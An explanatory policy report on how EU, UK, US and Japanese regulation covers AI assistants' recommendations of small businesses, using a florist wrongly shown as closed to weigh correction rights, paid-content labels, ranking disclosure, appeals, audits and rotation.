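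AI answers could fall into one of those gaps. The closest equivalent in the Digital Services Act is Article 27, which requires online platforms to state the main factors behind their recommendations. Online platforms here are services, such as Reddit, that publish material their users upload. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so Article 27 probably doesn't apply to it. If the repeal goes through, OpenAI may no longer have to state its main selection factors anywhere in the EU.

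A second problem is that the Digital Markets Act relies on the P2B Regulation for its definition of a search engine, as Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*. Göhsl argues that legislators should renegotiate the act first, since it needs adapting to AI anyway.

National governments' negotiating mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, still includes the repeal in its title. The Parliament and the Council were still negotiating in October 2026, according to BILL's automated legislative tracker, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Any agreement would need formal adoption, so the duty still applies for now.

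### ChatGPT joins the strictest tier

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated under the act (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The company has four months to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). Google Search has had the same status since 2023.

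Article 34 requires these services to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" they create. The listed risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, but not small businesses' loss of customers. The closest entries are consumer protection and non-discrimination, so a regulator might take an interest if an assistant kept sending people to closed shops or systematically left out shops in immigrant neighbourhoods. It would be much harder to fit either category to an assistant that only recommended well-documented florists more often than others.

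Under Article 37, the company must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether it has met its duties under the act, so the company could pass even if its assistant left out most of a town's florists, as long as it had assessed and reduced the risks that the act covers.

Article 40 could do more for research on small businesses. It lets approved researchers request a company's internal data through the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. Researchers must disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests, which would exclude those employed by companies that sell visibility services. University teams could apply, but only for research on systemic risks, and the company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets. A simpler route covers public data, which does not include private conversations with an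 assistant.

How these rules will work for a chatbot is still uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many answers to emerge only as the Commission begins to supervise OpenAI.

### Britain's two requirements for Google

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can write rules for a single company once it finds that the company has "strategic market status", as it did for Google's search engine in October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, because the CMA considered the proportion of people using Gemini "in a way akin to general search" to be "very low" (Press Gazette's *Google search AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation*). The CMA is keeping that exclusion under review, but for now small businesses have more protection in Google Search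 than in Gemini.

Under the first rule, the CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), Google must rank unpaid results, including those in AI features, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It may not consider whether a business advertises with Google, has withheld its content from Google's AI or has exercised legal rights against the company. It must rank its own services by the same criteria as competing ones, with an exemption of up to six months for testing new features.

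Google must also publish how its ranking works and warn of important changes. It must give 30 business days' notice if website owners could do something to avoid losing their place, as with a new spam policy. The notice period is 15 business days if they couldn't but the change may still shift rankings significantly, as with a better system for interpreting queries.

The rule has a large gap for local businesses. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* apply it to where Google places a map among the other results, but not to the map's design and presentation. The rule therefore probably doesn't cover Google's choice of three florists for the local pack. In AI Overviews, the rule protects "organic search results", which presumably include a florist whose website appears as a link. It is unclear whether the rule also covers a florist that the text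 names without a link.

The second rule covers Google's use of web content in its AI. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so a florist with a website qualifies. Google must let publishers withhold their pages from its AI features, for training models and for grounding answers, and may not rank those pages lower in ordinary search as a result. Google has three months longer to provide control over individual pages than to meet the other requirements. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 3 June 2026, Google may not get around a refusal by acquiring the same content from another source.

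Google plans to offer the opt-out controls worldwide, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*. They matter more to newspapers than to florists, most of whom want to appear in AI answers. Florists may benefit more from the statistics Google must provide on how often its AI features show a site's pages and how often people click on them. However, Google can combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a shop owner may not be able to tell which one is sending customers.

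Agarwal and Sen suggest making source links much more prominent, since opting out alone won't bring back lost visits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) objected that the British proposals would do little to help rival search engines reach users or obtain data. Both criticisms are fair, but a florist could still gain from better treatment within Google's search engine even if Google remained dominant.

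### Paid recommendations in the United States

Under the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, someone who recommends a product must clearly disclose any payment or other connection that customers wouldn't expect. The guides explain how the general ban on deceptive practices applies to endorsements. In 2013, the agency's staff reminded search engines to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones, including when a device reads them aloud. A company that secretly took money to name a florist in an assistant's answer would therefore risk a federal case.

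No general federal rule requires the company behind an answer engine to explain an unpaid recommendation. A law requiring this could face a constitutional challenge because US courts have treated search rankings as protected speech in several cases. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to AI answers.

Japan has focused on self-preferencing. Its law on smartphone software, fully in force since December 2025, bars a designated search engine from favouring its own services without a good reason. The law offers little to a small business, such as a florist, that wants to know why an assistant named its competitors.

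### A florist wrongly shown as closed

Suppose a florist in Leeds learns from a customer in late January that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews both describe the shop as permanently closed. Valentine's Day, one of the busiest days of the year, is about two weeks away.

The owner should first save dated screenshots and ask each assistant the question several times to see whether the error recurs. The cited pages may show where it comes from, such as a mistaken edit to a map listing or an old article about the shop leaving its previous address.

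The fastest remedies are free and don't depend on any of these rules. The owner can correct the shop's Google profile, claim a profile in ChatGPT, and put the current opening hours on the shop's website. The owner can also ask the site with the outdated article to correct it, because an assistant may keep finding the article. But none of this guarantees a corrected answer, so the owner has to keep checking.

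The British rules give the florist little extra help. If the overview cites the shop's own website for the false claim, the owner can report an inaccurate attribution, and Google must explain how. However, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) rejected calls for a dedicated complaints process for attribution, finding no convincing case for one. If the false claim comes from someone else's page, the florist has no obvious remedy under the publisher rule. Using the new controls to withdraw from AI Overviews could make things worse, because it might remove the one page that correctly describes the shop as open.

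The fair ranking rule has a formal route for challenging "manual actions", such as a decision by Google's staff to penalise a website for spam. A wrong label from a map listing or an AI summary probably isn't a manual action. Even if it were, the CMA expects a reply within 14 business days, so Google could answer a request received on Monday 1 February 2027 as late as 19 February, five days after Valentine's Day.

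Data protection law may help with ChatGPT, which neither British requirement covers. If the florist is a sole trader who works under their own name, a false statement about the shop may count as inaccurate personal data, which they can ask OpenAI to correct. OpenAI normally has a month to respond. If the florist is a limited company, it has no such right over information about the company.

A florist in Lyon would have much the same data right and could also read whatever OpenAI publishes about its main ranking factors, though that wouldn't stop ChatGPT from saying the shop is closed. A florist in Ohio would have neither. The owner could sue over a false statement, but would generally have to prove financial loss, and often that the company knew the statement was false or ignored clear signs that it was. The screenshots and a dated report to the company would help with that, but a lawsuit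 would probably cost more than the lost sales.

### Start with facts and payments

A workable regime should start with errors like the florist's, a wrong fact that the company could check in minutes. Businesses would have a right to see the basic facts an assistant holds about them, such as their address, opening hours and whether they are still open, and to have errors corrected within a few days. OpenAI and Google already offer most of this voluntarily, so a legal duty would mainly add a deadline and cover other assistants.

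The main burden is checking who is asking, because a competitor could otherwise pose as the owner and mark the shop as closed. The right would also have to exclude reviews and opinions, or owners would use it to remove honest criticism. A correction could still fail if the assistant's next search found the same outdated article, so the company would need to give the verified fact priority over search results.

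In its response to the British proposals, Google objected to assessing how much a ranking change had hurt each complainant, which it considered subjective and burdensome, according to the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026). That objection has some merit for rankings, but checking whether a shop is open doesn't require a subjective assessment.

Labels for paid content are the least controversial measure, because they cost little and OpenAI and Google already use them. The disagreement is over their scope. Several companies wanted the fair ranking rule to cover paid content or the design of search features, and a few, including Trainline and MoneySuperMarket, warned that paid and unpaid results were becoming harder to tell apart. The CMA left adverts out of the rule but listed greater transparency in search advertising among its possible next steps.

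A useful label for paid recommendations would cover commissions as well as adverts. Suppose a company earns $1 for every table its AI assistant books. If two restaurants suit a request equally well but only one takes bookings through the assistant, the company has a reason to favour that one, even though neither restaurant bought an advert.

### Can a model's choices be explained?

A published list of the main selection factors would help owners decide what to spend time on, and might save them from paying for useless optimisation. The online retailer Lovehoney asked the CMA for information concrete enough to show businesses the main factors behind their ranking. There are two serious objections to publishing such a list.

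One problem with disclosure is that it can help businesses manipulate rankings. If a company announced that it counts how many web pages mention a florist, some florists would buy mentions. The CMA therefore lets Google withhold information that could lead to manipulation. When Google changes an important ranking criterion, it must explain the aim of the change but not the "proxy signals" it uses to measure whether a page meets that aim. For example, favouring florists that are open now would be an aim, and the number of pages listing a shop's opening hours would be a proxy.

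This dividing line is sensible because businesses can meet many honest aims most easily by being honest. A florist who learns that opening hours matter will probably publish the correct ones. But the line also lets a company disclose only generalities such as "relevance and quality", which no florist can act on. Secrecy offers only limited protection, since outsiders have already estimated which features are associated with a business being named.

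The other objection is that a language model may have no list of factors to disclose. Nobody wrote a rule giving reviews 20% of the weight, and the model's own explanations are too unreliable to replace such a list. But the company chooses the search service, the databases, the filters and the model's instructions, and it can describe them.

The company can also measure the rest by running a test like the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues on its own assistant. It could then publish, for example, that adding opening hours raised a florist's chance of being named by two percentage points. This figure would be an average and could change with the next model, so it would need a date and regular updates. It would still be more useful than a list of factors written by the company's lawyers.

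Google has offered to publish an explanation of how it presents search results fairly within AI Overviews and AI Mode. That explanation would need to cover more than ordinary search, because Xu and colleagues found that overviews often cite websites missing from its first page of results.

Google also argued that the CMA had underestimated the cost of the whole fair ranking requirement and overstated its benefits. The CMA calculated that the benefits would outweigh the costs even if the rule raised the value of Google's search engine by less than 0.01%. This suggests the cost is small, but doesn't show that the rule will produce that gain.

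### Notice and appeal

When an AI company deliberately removes a business from its answers, for example because it suspects fake reviews, it should tell the business why and let it challenge the decision. The platform-to-business regulation already requires marketplaces and booking sites to give reasons when they suspend a seller. In Britain, Google must offer an outside dispute process to websites that it has manually excluded from its search index. Yelp and several news publishers wanted broader appeal rights.

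Removal is hard to define. A florist that appears in 10% of answers is absent from the other 90%, mostly by chance, and a notice for each absence would be meaningless. Google similarly told the CMA that logging every complaint about a ranking change would be unworkable. An appeal therefore makes sense only for an identifiable decision, such as blocking a website, suspending a profile or marking a shop as closed. The duty should cover automated blocks as well as decisions by staff, because otherwise a company could avoid it by letting software decide.

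The British rules also require Google to pass feedback to the CMA if at least 50 publishers report that the same change to Google's ranking is harming a market. The publishers must report within 30 business days of the change's full introduction. Google proposed the 50-publisher threshold. Separate brands and websites count as separate publishers even if one company owns them all, so a media group with 50 websites could meet the threshold alone. If a change severely harmed all 12 florists in a town, they would need 38 other publishers to report it too. The CMA can also act on its own initiative and accepts comments through trade associations, which is probably the florists' best chance.

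### Auditors and published figures

Outside auditors with access to the company's records could test whether an assistant favours businesses that advertise or leaves out a certain kind of business without good reason. The CMA first proposed an independent audit of how Google handles ranking, and Trainline, Skyscanner and Guardian Media Group supported the proposal. Google called this unnecessary and inefficient and offered to audit itself. The CMA dropped the requirement and will rely at first on an implementation plan and regular compliance reports from Google. The reports must mention any audits Google has carried out. The CMA can still commission an outside expert if it has concerns.

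This arrangement tests fairness poorly, because the company under suspicion supplies most of the evidence. But audits have fixed costs, which burden companies with small assistants most. If an audit cost a hypothetical $2 million, OpenAI would pay just over a cent for each of its EU users, while a rival with a million users would pay $2 for each. Exempting companies below a size threshold would avoid this burden but leave their assistants unexamined.

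Auditors also need a specific question to answer, because an audit that checks only whether the company followed its own procedures could miss florists who never appear in the assistant's answers. Auditors would need data showing which businesses the assistant found and which it then named, with users' identities removed. Even then, a rare question from a small town might identify the person who asked it.

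Published exposure statistics would cost less and be available to everyone. A company could publish some of the measures in the minimum audit report, calculated from real use, for each town and trade that users ask about often enough. Google's duty in Britain is narrower, because each publisher sees only the figures for its own pages. Private figures like these favour chains, which can compare hundreds of outlets. A public table would give an independent florist the same view of the local market as a chain.

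The figures could mislead if companies tried to improve them. A company could reduce the number of florists never named by mentioning each one once, at the end of a long answer to an obscure question. Regulators would have to weight mentions by how many people saw them, and check the company's list of florists against an outside source so that shops missing from the list were still counted.

### Taking turns

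Rotation would go further than disclosure because it would change who gets customers. When several businesses suit a request equally well, the assistant would name each equally often over many answers. Computer scientists who study rankings call a related idea "fairness of exposure". Rotation would stop a small early lead from growing into a permanent one and give new florists a chance to collect their first reviews.

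Rotation could send people to worse shops. Suppose six florists could fill three places, and the best three satisfy 80% of customers. If the other three satisfy 78%, rotating all six lowers the average to 79%, which means one more disappointed customer in every 100. If the other three satisfy only 60%, the average falls to 70%, and ten more customers in every 100 are disappointed. The harm therefore depends on how much the florists differ in quality, and an assistant often has too little information about small shops to judge that.

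Having equally good businesses take turns being mentioned would also invite a new kind of cheating. If six equally good florists take turns, each gets a sixth of the mentions. If one owner registered the same shop under five names, that owner would hold five of ten listings and get half the mentions. The rule would have to count owners rather than listings, which would also stop a chain from getting a turn for every branch.

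None of the rules in the table requires rotation, and a fixed quota would be hard to justify on present evidence. An assistant could test rotation on a small share of requests and compare customer satisfaction with and without it. Answers already vary by chance, so few users would notice. But rotation helps only the florists that the assistant has found, so it would still leave out a shop that the assistant wrongly treats as closed.
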